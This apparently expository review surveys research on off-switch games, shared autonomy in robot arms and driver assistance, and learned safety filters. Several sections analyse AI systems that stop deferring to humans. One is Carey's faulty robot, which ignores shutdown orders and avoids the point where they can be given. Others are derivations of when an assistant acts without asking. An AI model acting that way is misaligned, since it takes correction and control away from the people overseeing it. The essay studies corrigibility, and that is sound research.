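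With so small a margin, it matters whether the human might answer wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is in no position to judge, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact dividing line when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the human errs according to β as before. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

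|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With σ = 10 and β = 5, the robot should wait as long as μ is between −10 and 10. Doubling β narrows that range to ±5, and halving σ instead narrows it to ±2.5, so a robot can stop deferring sooner as its confidence grows than as its doubts about the human grow. Benavoli and colleagues likewise proved in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

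Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies waits more readily but is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the game to any belief and any pattern of human error. Acting without asking is better when the expected loss from the human's mistaken refusals is greater than the expected loss that correct refusals prevent. In the second hotel example, suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. The expected loss from mistaken refusals is then 0.9 × 45 × ε, or 40.5ε, and correct refusals prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 × (1 − ε), or 0.5(1 − ε). The two are equal when ε is about 1.2%, the figure Neth gives. Above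 that, the assistant should book without asking.

A 2% chance that the answer is misheard or insincere is therefore enough to stop the assistant from deferring. Neth adds that an incentive to listen is weaker than an incentive to defer. The assistant should always be willing to hear Alice's answer, because good information never makes its own decision worse on average, but at that error rate it will book the hotel whatever she says. A lane-keeping assistant could likewise register the driver's resistance on the wheel, judge it more likely to be a startled reflex than a considered objection, and keep steering.

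### Confidence in a faulty model

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about what the human wants, but it has the right description of what it is uncertain about. Carey mainly objects that a programming error can make that description wrong. In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9, and otherwise has one with a sign error, 2 + 52θ.

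The faulty robot calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe alternative, so nothing it learns about θ can change its decision, and it ignores an order to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so no strategy makes the game worth playing. The robot is uncertain about θ throughout, but that uncertainty doesn't affect its mistake.

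Carey then changes the robot so that it always obeys the shutdown order, whatever it has concluded about the human's wishes. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an expected gain of 0.9. Even this works only if the robot has to pass through a state where the human can give the order, because the faulty robot will avoid that state if it can. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes a correctly working robot shut down too. A reward that exactly matches what the robot would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate piece of code that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong.

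*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post by Freedman and Gleave, examines how far results of this kind carry over to real systems and identifies more assumptions they depend on. ("Corrigible" describes a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off.) If the game lasts a hundred rounds and the human says "shut down" in the first, the best robot stays on and proposes something else in the second. Giving the human a "wait" instruction as well removes this problem, because "shut down" then means that nothing else is worth trying either. If every question carries a penalty, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. In most of these failures, though, the robot pauses or acts cautiously, and is unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human has just rejected.

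In the comments under the post, one of its two authors replies to Carey that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that as far as he knows the game's inventors never believed it covered Carey's case. He also doubts that strict corrigibility is desirable, because an assistant that sought approval for every minor action would be unbearable. He thinks it would be better for the assistant to ask only when it was uncertain, provided its uncertainty was well calibrated. But he accepts that Carey's objection applies again once a machine has learned all it can. A machine convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may interpret their request for chocolate as reluctance to admit to plain tastes.

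Hadfield-Menell makes a more modest claim for the theory in an interview with Filan (2021). He calls games of this type an analytical tool and says that building current systems as solutions to them would not by itself do much to reduce the gravest risks. He also traces many failures, in theory and in practice, to missing features. For example, he says Facebook measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. Filan adds that a learner can recover if its starting probability for the truth is off by a factor of two, but not if it left out the truth altogether. Similarly, an assistant that considers only passing and drifting cannot infer that the driver is avoiding a pothole.

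These replies fairly describe what the theory was for, but they don't answer Carey's practical point. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a similar criticism, that the off-switch result applies only to a machine already trying to serve the human's interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes strictly ranking a machine's objectives, so that it considers the reward for its task only after meeting safety constraints such as those on shutdown. Cars can use a simpler safeguard, a steering motor too weak to overpower a driver's firm grip. The driver can then override the software whatever it has inferred, which is close to the separate mechanism Carey asks for.

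### When each side has private information

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption and found that even a perfectly rational human should not always have the last word. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

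| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the risk of a crash is too great, and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code at once and waits only when it has the new code, the average rises to 7/4. The person responds the same way as before, and only one of the four cases has a different payoff. Old code on version 1.0, which the person would have refused, now runs and earns 3.

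The driver and the assistant often have different information. The driver knows why the car is moving out, but the assistant's rear sensors may have picked up a motorcycle that the driver hasn't seen. Garber and colleagues proved that when one party knows everything the other does, that party can safely make every decision. When each knows something the other doesn't, it can be best for the assistant to act at once on some observations and defer on others. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists four conditions that together ensure that a machine that learns people's goals will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the machine knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

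Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often, as can giving the assistant less information. If either party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions. But a very limited message, such as a warning light on a wing mirror, can lead the assistant to defer less than it would with no message. In all these cases, the extra information or communication never lowers the payoff that the two can achieve together, so less deference is not necessarily worse for the driver.

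Cars may also have several assistants working at once. Agrawal and colleagues proved that two machines that would each defer when alone will also defer together if the combined value of their actions is the sum of the separate values. Otherwise, the pair can stop deferring. The values of a lane-keeping system's and an automatic brake's actions are unlikely to add up this way, because hard braking changes how much grip the tyres have left for steering.

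## Inferring the goal and blending two sets of commands

After an assistant estimates what the driver wants, it must decide how far to turn the steering wheel. It could follow the driver's command or steer by itself, but many systems combine the two commands, which researchers call *shared autonomy*. Much of the research concerns robot arms that a person controls remotely. A joystick often moves in fewer directions than the arm does, so even picking up a cup is tedious, and people welcome help if the robot reaches for the right cup.

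### Averaging the commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, describe this help as a weighted average. At each instant the robot has the user's input U and its own prediction P of the movement that would take the user to their goal. It carries out

(1 − α)U + αP.

The blending weight α runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does. To find P, the robot uses Bayesian inference from the user's movements to pick the most probable goal among the objects in view, then plans a path to it. If the user has taken a much longer route than reaching the cup would require, the cup is probably not the goal. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* proposes that α should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction, so that the user stays in control when the robot is unsure.

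Suppose −1 means steering fully left and +1 fully right. A driver steers at −0.4 to pass the cyclist, but the assistant predicts that the driver wants to stay in the lane, so its command is 0, or straight ahead. With α at 0.25, the final command is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0 = −0.3. The car still moves out but leaves the cyclist less room than the driver intended. To follow the intended path, the driver would have to steer at about −0.53.

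Averaging can also produce a command that neither side would have chosen. Suppose a heavy box lies in the middle of the lane, with room to pass on both sides. The driver steers at −1, the assistant at +1, and α is 0.5. The result is 0, and the car drives straight into the box. Unequal weights can cause the same problem. The final command is 2α − 1, so if the car needs a command of at least 0.6 in either direction to clear the box, every α between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a collision. Better inference of the goal would not help, because the assistant already has the goal right and differs from the driver only in its choice of route.

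How quickly α should rise with the robot's confidence is partly a matter of taste. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid robot, which helped little even when its confidence was high, with an aggressive one, which helped a lot even when its confidence was low. People preferred the aggressive robot for tasks that were very hard to do with a joystick, and the timid one when the robot had predicted the wrong goal. On easy tasks, some liked the small gain in speed and others wanted to keep control. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

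Aggressive help also makes it harder for the robot to learn how a particular person steers. If the robot pulls towards the wrong object, the person pulls back, so the path it records is partly a reaction to the robot's mistake.

### Helping before the goal is certain

A robot that waits for confidence gives little help early on, and among many objects it may never become confident about one of them. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, let the robot help with all the plausible goals at once. For each goal g, the system works out Q(g, a), the total cost of reaching g if the robot takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. It then weights these costs by b(g), the current probability of each goal, and looks for the action with the lowest sum:

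Σ b(g) × Q(g, a).

For example, suppose a robot hand starts some way back from two cups, one ahead to its left and the other ahead to its right. In this illustration, moving forward costs 6 whichever cup the user wants, while moving left costs 5 if they want the left cup and 9 if they want the right one. When the two cups are equally likely, moving left has an expected cost of 7, so the hand moves forward. It turns left only when the probability of the left cup rises above 0.75. If the hand is already directly between the cups, no movement helps with both, and the robot helps more as it becomes more confident about which cup the user wants, much as in blending.

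Hindsight optimization simplifies the calculation by assuming that the goal will become known right after the next step. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user keeps supplying commands and would probably find such movements frustrating. They also add a penalty for departing from the user's command.

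The system updates its goal probabilities only from the joystick commands and ignores where the arm goes. Otherwise the robot would move towards the cup it had rated likely, count that movement as evidence for that cup and raise its probability further. A lane-keeping assistant that inferred the driver's intention from the car's path could have the same problem, since it partly controls that path.

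Ten people with experience in robotics used both this method and blending to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the new method and used the joystick less. They recognised that they were faster, yet they tended to prefer blending, with a mean rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method). With so few participants the preference was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what Javdani and colleagues had expected. People reported feeling more in control with blending, and one complained that the new method seemed to have a mind of its own.

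The people who liked the new method had often changed how they worked, letting the robot do most of the moving and nudging it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. The difference in speed also depends on the version of blending tested. That version based its confidence on the distance to the nearest object and gave no help at the starting position, while the new method began helping at once.

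Choosing an action by its expected cost could also prevent the collision with the box. If the cost function penalizes collisions, driving straight on will have a high expected cost whichever side the driver prefers. The experiment's cost function didn't penalize them, so the study doesn't show how well the method avoids obstacles.

### Replacing an action only when it is worse for every goal

Both of these methods adjust the person's command more or less continuously. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance, that replaces the command only when the replacement would be better whatever the person wants. The researchers tested it mainly on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a rocket between two flags. The flags can be in any of nine places, and the assistant cannot see them.

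IDA has two main parts. The first, the "copilot", is a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case an expert player's actions. It adds some noise to the human's command and then removes it, which moves the command closer to what an expert might do. The second part, a program trained by trial and error with the flags in view, estimates how good any action is for a given landing site.

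At each moment, IDA compares the human's action with the copilot's for every possible site. It scores +1 for each site where the copilot's action is better and −1 for each site where it is worse, then averages the scores. It replaces the human's action only if the average is 1, meaning the copilot's action is better for every site. If it is better for eight sites and worse for the ninth, the average is 7/9 and the human's action stands. The rule doesn't require a blending weight or an estimate of which site is most likely.

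Eight people played the game alone, with IDA, and with a copilot that was always on, without being told which they had.

| | Landed at the flags | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Always-on copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

IDA had by far the most successful landings, but more than twice as many crashes as the always-on copilot. If running out of time and landing in the wrong place are equally bad, IDA and the always-on copilot have the same average loss when a crash is about six times as bad as either. If a crash is worse than that, the always-on copilot is better. The difference hardly matters in a game, but a real crash is usually far more than six times as bad as a delay.

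Participants rated IDA above the always-on copilot for ease, for feeling in control and for how much their own inputs affected the rocket. On the last measure, they rated it about the same as flying alone. They therefore got much better results without feeling they had given up control, unlike some people who used Javdani and colleagues' arm.

An always-on copilot can also make an expert perform much worse. In a separate task, a simulated expert moved a two-jointed arm to targets and hit 18.8 a minute, both alone and with IDA. With the always-on copilot it hit none, perhaps because the copilot couldn't tell exactly where the target was. McMahan and colleagues proved that IDA does at least as well as the human alone when the human is near-perfect, and at least as well as the copilot when the human is very poor. In practice, both results depend on good estimates of each action's value. When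 the researchers trained the estimator without varying the starting positions, it did badly in unfamiliar situations and IDA became less effective.

If the possible goals near the cyclist are passing and staying in the lane, IDA would not steer a passing driver back, because that is worse if the goal is to pass. It would also let an inattentive driver drift for as long as passing remained possible. Once an oncoming lorry made it dangerous to leave the lane for any purpose, IDA would step in, much as a safety filter that ignores goals would. The rule avoids many wrong overrides but misses more errors. It also lets an absurd goal block an override as easily as a likely one, which is why McMahan and colleagues suggest weighting the goals by probability or removing unlikely ones.

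The rule depends only on which action is better, not by how much. An assistant that followed it strictly could override an adequate action because its own was slightly smoother. The designer could prevent this by requiring the improvement to exceed c, the fixed penalty for an override in the earlier threshold.

### Reading goals from a scene

A designer usually has to tell these systems what the possible goals are, or at least what kind of goal to expect. A vision-language model can instead propose goals from an image and use general knowledge to choose between them. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person steering a robot that holds a jar of pasta. The person almost certainly wants the pasta in the cooking pot, but a method that relies on distance would choose a laptop if the jar were closer to it.

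Casper runs in the background while the person steers the robot. In one call, GPT-4o lists the tasks that make sense in the scene, leaving out, for example, putting something down when the gripper is empty. In a second call, it looks at recent images, with an arrow marking the gripper's movement, and chooses the most likely task. Casper makes this second call several times in parallel. It describes the task aloud only if enough of the answers agree, and the person then accepts or rejects it with a key. The robot takes over only if the person accepts. It then carries out the task using one of eight ready-made skills, such as pouring or pressing a button, and returns control.

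Thirteen people used Casper to fetch and pour pasta, move toys between rooms and open several kinds of door. They succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 76% when they steered without help. With two older methods of inferring the target object, which used distance or the history of movement, they succeeded 40% and 45% of the time. Average completion time fell from 256 seconds without help to 219 with Casper. The older methods did worse than no help because people had to recover from the methods' mistakes.

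Agreement between repeated answers reduced false predictions, but it is an imperfect measure of confidence because a model can make the same mistake every time. Some participants found Casper slow to respond. One said that it sometimes understood the task but failed to finish it, leaving the robot in a position harder to control. All the participants were able-bodied, although people with motor impairments are among those Casper could help most.

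Casper infers only the next step, but someone picking up an apple might want to put it on a plate, drop it in a basket or hand it to somebody. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model, VIM, to identify both the current action and the "mission" it serves. They collected 6,600 recordings of robots from eleven sources and labelled them with 13,653 actions and 9,702 missions. AI models wrote the labels, and people checked about half of the recordings. VIM receives four moments from the recent video and a list of completed actions, but no instruction from the operator.

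VIM's descriptions of the mission averaged 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. GPT-4o scored 0.47 and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna 0.55, though neither had trained on these labels. VIM's score fell to 0.72 when neither the action's label nor the mission's had appeared in training, but was still higher than the others.

VIM already scored 0.78 at the start of an action, before the arm had made the movement, and reached only 0.85 near the end. Most of its success must therefore come from the scene, the completed actions and what usually happens in such recordings. This makes early help possible, but a person who wants something unusual has to overcome a strong prediction that they want something more typical.

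Jia and colleagues also connected VIM to a robot arm in five tasks. The operator began each task by hand, checked the mission VIM inferred and, if it was right, let a second model finish the task. Over five trials per task, operators spent 35% less time steering with VIM than with GPT-4o in its place, and 40% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. But the robot moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so operators who steered less didn't always finish sooner.

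### Combining plans instead of steering commands

A vision-language model can also avoid the collision with the box by first combining the driver's and the assistant's intentions and working out the steering angles later. Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFe-Copilot* that averaging two paths may produce one that no longer matches any sensible intention. Their system first puts both sides into words, labelling the car's planned path "stop", "turn", "slow down" or "drive forward" and describing the driver's use of the pedals and steering with phrases such as "strong" braking or steering "to the left".

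The model, OpenAI's o3, then receives these descriptions, the driver's state and three images from the last second. It infers why the driver intervened and chooses the driver's plan, the car's plan or a new one that combines parts of both. In one scene, the driver steers left across a solid yellow line to avoid an open car door while traffic approaches. The system treats the crossing as temporary and predicts that the car will merge back when it is safe. Ordinary path-planning and steering software turns the chosen plan into movement.

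Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on 40 simulated scenes with a mock driver whose plans were correct 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The system accepted every correct plan, so its only mistakes about the driver were accepting incorrect ones. When only 25% of the driver's plans were correct, 80% of the plans it accepted were correct. Fixed rules written by a language model rejected nearly half of the correct plans, in some cases because they never allowed the car to cross a solid line.

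In a survey of 38 people who saw the same images and descriptions, participants agreed with the system's decision 92% of the time. Their agreement shows that the decisions seemed reasonable, which is weaker evidence than safe driving. In a separate simulated benchmark, the system asked for human input when the car's own planner was unsure. The collision rate was 39%, compared with 46% when the planner drove alone, so part of the gain came from the human input. Nguyen and colleagues leave more extensive tests with live drivers for later work.

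*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines the user's commands and the AI's at the level of movement, without averaging them. It uses a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into movements of a robot arm. The user says what they want, and the model does most of the reaching. These models often identify the right object but fumble when grasping or releasing it, so Assistron asks the user to take part at those points.

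It decides when to do so with two checks. A small detector uses the wrist camera to estimate the probability that a grasp or release is near, and the main model must also be about to open or close the gripper. If both checks are positive, the gripper stops acting on its own and the joystick starts to influence the arm's motion. The user can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

Assistron then treats the joystick command as evidence of the movement the user intends, and uses Bayes' rule to update the model's own probabilities for different movements. Applied to the box in the lane, with illustrative numbers, the calculation looks like this:

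| | Left of the box | Straight on | Right of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability according to the model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the driver's command | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Combined probability** | **0.94** | **0** | **0.06** |

The car most likely goes left, as the driver wanted, and never goes straight on. The real system works with continuous movements and has to approximate this calculation. One setting specifies how precise the joystick command is, which determines how closely the arm follows it. When people used the arm to put a grape in a drawer, movements were significantly shorter with this method than with linear blending or the joystick alone.

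Seventeen novices then used Assistron to rearrange objects on a table. On average they completed 91% of the subtasks, compared with 96% using the joystick alone and 14% when the model acted on spoken instructions without their help. Assistron was slightly slower than the joystick, at 325 seconds compared with 306, but people were steering or speaking for only 57% of that time. They reported less mental and physical effort and found it easier to use, but they trusted it less than the joystick and were less likely to say it did what they wanted. The people who were slowest with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron, so the average may understate the benefit for those who need help.

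### A slow model and a fast controller

Large models are often too slow to steer. In Jia and colleagues' tests, VIM took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to identify a mission on a consumer graphics card. GPT-5.6 Luna took about 2 seconds over the internet, and GPT-4o took more than 3. A car at 50 km/h covers about 10 metres in 0.7 seconds and 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, so a steering command from GPT-4o could come too late to avoid a cyclist.

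The usual solution is to have the slow model name a goal that stays valid for a while, such as "put the apple on the plate" or "pass the cyclist". A faster program then works out the movements from the latest images or sensor readings. If the apple rolls a few centimetres, the fast program can follow it without running the slow model again. In Jia and colleagues' system, the model that moves the arm issues about 15 commands a second while the mission stays the same. Casper passes a skill and an object to ready-made routines, and SAFe-Copilot passes a plan to the steering software.

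In Assistron, by contrast, the user names the goal aloud, and one model both interprets it and moves the arm. The model takes about 60 milliseconds to produce a batch of movements, so Assistron starts calculating the next batch while the arm carries out the previous one. By the time the new batch is ready, the time for its first few movements has passed, so Assistron discards them. This let it respond to the user 15 times a second instead of 8.

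A fast controller will carry out the wrong task as smoothly as the right one, and blending can leave the person too little control to stop it. Suppose a robot arm is heading for the wrong cup with a command of +0.6, the user wants it to move at −0.3, and the robot's weight in the blend, α, is 0.5. The user would have to push the joystick to −1.2, which is beyond its limit of −1. If α were 0.25, −0.6 would be enough. So if α rises with the robot's confidence, a wrong goal is hardest to correct when the robot is most confident in it.

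Assistron's method has a related weakness. If the driver wants to drive straight over an empty paper bag in the road, no steering command can overcome the model's zero probability for going straight. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a user's correction may conflict with the model's predictions, and that small corrections can't reliably repair a serious misunderstanding of the instruction. They suggest detecting such conflicts and returning full control to the joystick.

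A correctly inferred goal can also become outdated within moments. Jia and colleagues warn that many manipulation actions last only a few seconds, so after a delay of more than two seconds, the inferred goal may no longer match what the robot is doing. In one of Song and colleagues' demonstrations, the user had opened a drawer and told the robot to put a grape in it, but the robot kept the drawer as its goal until the user steered the robot away with the joystick.

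Asking the user to approve the goal, as Casper and VIM's operators do, catches many wrong goals before the robot acts, but it doesn't help if the user changes their mind afterwards. A driver might approve "pass the cyclist", start moving out and then see a motorcycle coming up from behind. If the controller keeps pursuing the approved goal, it will steer against the driver just as they try to move back in. The driver's resistance on the wheel has to cancel the goal at once, without waiting for the slow model to infer a new one.

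## Safety filters that change a command only near danger

A safety filter is a program that passes a command through unchanged unless it would lead towards a defined failure, such as a car hitting a cyclist or an oncoming lorry. Its designer has to specify what counts as failure and how the car responds to its controls. The filter then checks whether the car could still stay safe after each command. It doesn't need to estimate the driver's goal or whether the driver is making an error, because a driver who swings out to pass a cyclist and one who drifts out while reading a phone both want to avoid a collision.

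As a result, a filter ignores most mistakes, including an inattentive driver's drift across the centre line of an empty road.

### Measuring the room that is left

Let x be the state of the car and its surroundings, including its position, speed and direction. Let ℓ(x) be the margin, the distance to the nearest failure, which is negative once the failure has happened. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin the car would have from now on if something drove it as safely as possible:

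V(x) = max over all ways of driving [ min over all future moments of ℓ ].

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead, with no room to steer round it. Full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The margin is 40 metres, but V is 15, the distance that would be left between the car and the lorry after full braking. If the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second when it is 25 metres away, V is 0. If it is any closer at that speed, V is negative and a crash is certain, even though the car has not yet hit anything.

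The state-action value Q(x, u) is the smallest margin the car would have if it carried out command u for one step and then drove as safely as possible. V(x) is therefore the highest Q(x, u) of any command. In the example, full braking has a Q of 15. Coasting for a tenth of a second takes the car 2 metres closer at the same speed, so its Q is 13.

### Waiting for the last moment, or acting early

A last-resort filter leaves the driver free until V reaches 0, then takes over completely with the safest command. The driver approaching the lorry can coast until about 25 metres away, and then the car brakes as hard as it can. Some military aircraft use a similar principle to pull up automatically just before they would hit the ground. If the values of V are exact, every override prevents a failure that would otherwise have become unavoidable, so there are very few wrong overrides. But the correction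 is sudden and at full strength, and any error in the values can make it come too late.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, designed a "human-centered" filter that acts earlier and more gently. At each step, it chooses the command closest to the driver's own that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.

Suppose V is 1, γ is 0.9 and the driver's command has a Q of 0.7. A last-resort filter would allow the command because it leaves a wide safety margin. The human-centered filter requires a Q of at least 0.9, so it chooses the nearest command that meets this requirement. If the driver is steering at −0.6, the safest command is −0.2 with a Q of 1, and Q changes evenly between the two, the filter steers at about −0.33, two-thirds of the way to the safest command. With γ at 0.7, the value used in the experiment described below,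 the driver's command would just pass.

The rule works because the next state's V is never lower than the Q of the command that led to it. If every command has a Q of at least 0.9V, V can lose at most a tenth of its value in one step, so it can shrink towards 0 but never drop below it. As long as V starts at 0 or above, some command always satisfies the rule, because the safest one has a Q equal to V.

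A higher γ makes the filter step in sooner. If the car approaching the lorry makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.9, the filter first brakes a coasting car about 45 metres away. At 40 metres, it would brake a coasting car at about a quarter of full strength. With γ at 0.7, it would first step in at about 32 metres. Early braking is easier to tolerate, but it also corrects some drivers who were about to brake anyway. In terms of the earlier threshold, a designer who raises γ accepts more wrong overrides so that each one does less harm.

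Rules of this kind come from the theory of control barrier functions, which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out along with uses in cars and walking robots. A barrier function h is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches 0:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that equals 0 when h does. The machine can move freely in the middle of the safe region but can't move outwards at its edge.

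Working out a barrier function usually requires equations for how the machine moves, which are hard to write for a racing car at the limit of its grip. Oh and colleagues instead used trial and error in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, to train a neural network to estimate Q. They showed that Q can serve as the barrier function, so the filter can compare commands without equations for the car.

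### A test with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues tested the filters on 83 people in the same simulator. One group drove without a filter, one with a last-resort filter and one with the human-centered filter. Everyone drove for 5 minutes without help, then 10 minutes in their assigned condition, then another 5 minutes without help.

The human-centered filter was active 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 versus 0.305). If those averages cover only the time when each filter was active, multiplying them by the share of active time gives about 0.056 and 0.060. In that case, the two filters changed the drivers' input by nearly the same total amount, and the main difference was that the human-centered filter spread its changes over more of the drive.

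The table shows how the human-centered filter compared with each alternative.

| | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Safer | About as safe |
| Felt control | No loss found | Higher |
| Comfort | No loss found | Higher |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

The advantage over the last-resort filter was therefore in how the help felt, as expected, because both filters aim to prevent the same failures. The study found no loss of comfort or felt control, but if the groups were of equal size, each had only about 28 people, so it could have missed a modest drop.

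D'Oleire Uquillas's article on Princeton University's AI blog, *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, is somewhat more enthusiastic. He writes that the human-centered filter kept failures near zero and produced smoother driving than the last-resort filter. He describes ratings of trust, predictability and competence only as "trending" in its favour, which falls short of an established difference. However, collisions with other cars did not fall significantly, possibly because the room beside another car, unlike the edge of a track, depends on what that car's driver does next. Other road users are the main danger for the driver near the cyclist, so the study provides less evidence about that case than its overall safety result suggests.

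The final unassisted session could reveal over-reliance. Everyone had gained ten minutes of practice by then, so people could have driven better than in the first session even if they had come to rely too much on the filters. A better test is to compare them with the group that never had a filter, which should have improved more if the filters had made people careless or kept them from learning. This comparison can detect only dependence that forms within ten minutes. A driver who used such a filter every day for a year would have much more time to lose the habit of leaving their own safety margin.

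A study with a robot arm also suggests that how a machine helps affects how much control people feel they have. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), participants rated assistance that respected safety limits higher on control, support and safety than two other kinds of shared autonomy. They reported feeling less in control when the help departed from what they meant to do.

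### When the safety value is wrong

The proof that V never drops below 0 applies only to exact values, and a neural network's estimates are approximate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) concludes that learned safety values do not guarantee safety by themselves. If a network gives a fatal command a Q of 0.9 when the true value is −0.1, the filter lets the command through.

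Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, measured errors of this kind in a filter for a language model steering a simulated car. The filter recognised 99% of the actions from which its fallback could keep the car safe, but only 56% of those from which it could not. Because it overestimated the fallback's ability to rescue the car, a last-resort filter with the same fault would often wait too long to intervene.

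Engineers can test a trained filter on many simulated drives and use the results to set a more cautious threshold. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound how often future ones will occur. The bound covers the range of conditions in the test drives and may not cover the worst case, so a filter tested on dry roads could satisfy it and still fail on ice.

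Another approach adjusts the threshold while the machine is running. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares its safety value at one moment with the updated value at the next, and uses the difference to decide when to take over. This keeps down the average rate of actions that are unsafe according to the learned value. It gives less protection against a danger that the network consistently fails to detect, because the successive values would agree.

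A formal proof would be stronger. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) gives conditions that, if met, prove a learned Q's safety properties. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, this is difficult because the proof has to follow a whole set of possible states through the network at once.

Even with perfect values, a filter can have no safe command to choose, as when a lorry pulls out so close that a crash is unavoidable. If V is −1 and γ is 0.9, the rule requires a Q of at least −0.9, but the best available is −1, so no command satisfies it. *FAITH* (2026) points out that a filter that looks for the closest safe command doesn't define a least harmful one when none is safe. The designer has to add a fallback, such as choosing the highest Q. But if ℓ measures only distance, that fallback may treat hitting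 a hedge and hitting the cyclist as equally bad. To prefer the hedge, the filter needs a ranking of harms as well as a definition of failure.

### Defining failure in words

Failure is fairly easy to define on a racetrack, but the definition still determines what the driver may do. Engineers who wanted drivers to be able to slide a real car sideways on purpose counted a slide as a failure only if the car could not recover from it. A filter that treated every slide as a failure would have stopped the drivers from sliding the car at all.

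In a home or a hospital, people often know what should not happen but can't write it as an equation. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) therefore lets a person add to a robot's definition of failure by speaking to it. A vision-language model identifies the area the person means, and the robot updates its filter while operating. *AnySafe* (2025) instead uses an example image and treats situations similar enough to it as failures. Most work of this kind filters commands from the robot's own software, but the same calculation could apply to commands from a person.

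*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn each instruction into a short form that a person can easily check, with fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. In 60 attempts, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked the user for clarification the other 8 times. The robot then finds the object with its cameras and simulates possible movements to check whether they break the rule.

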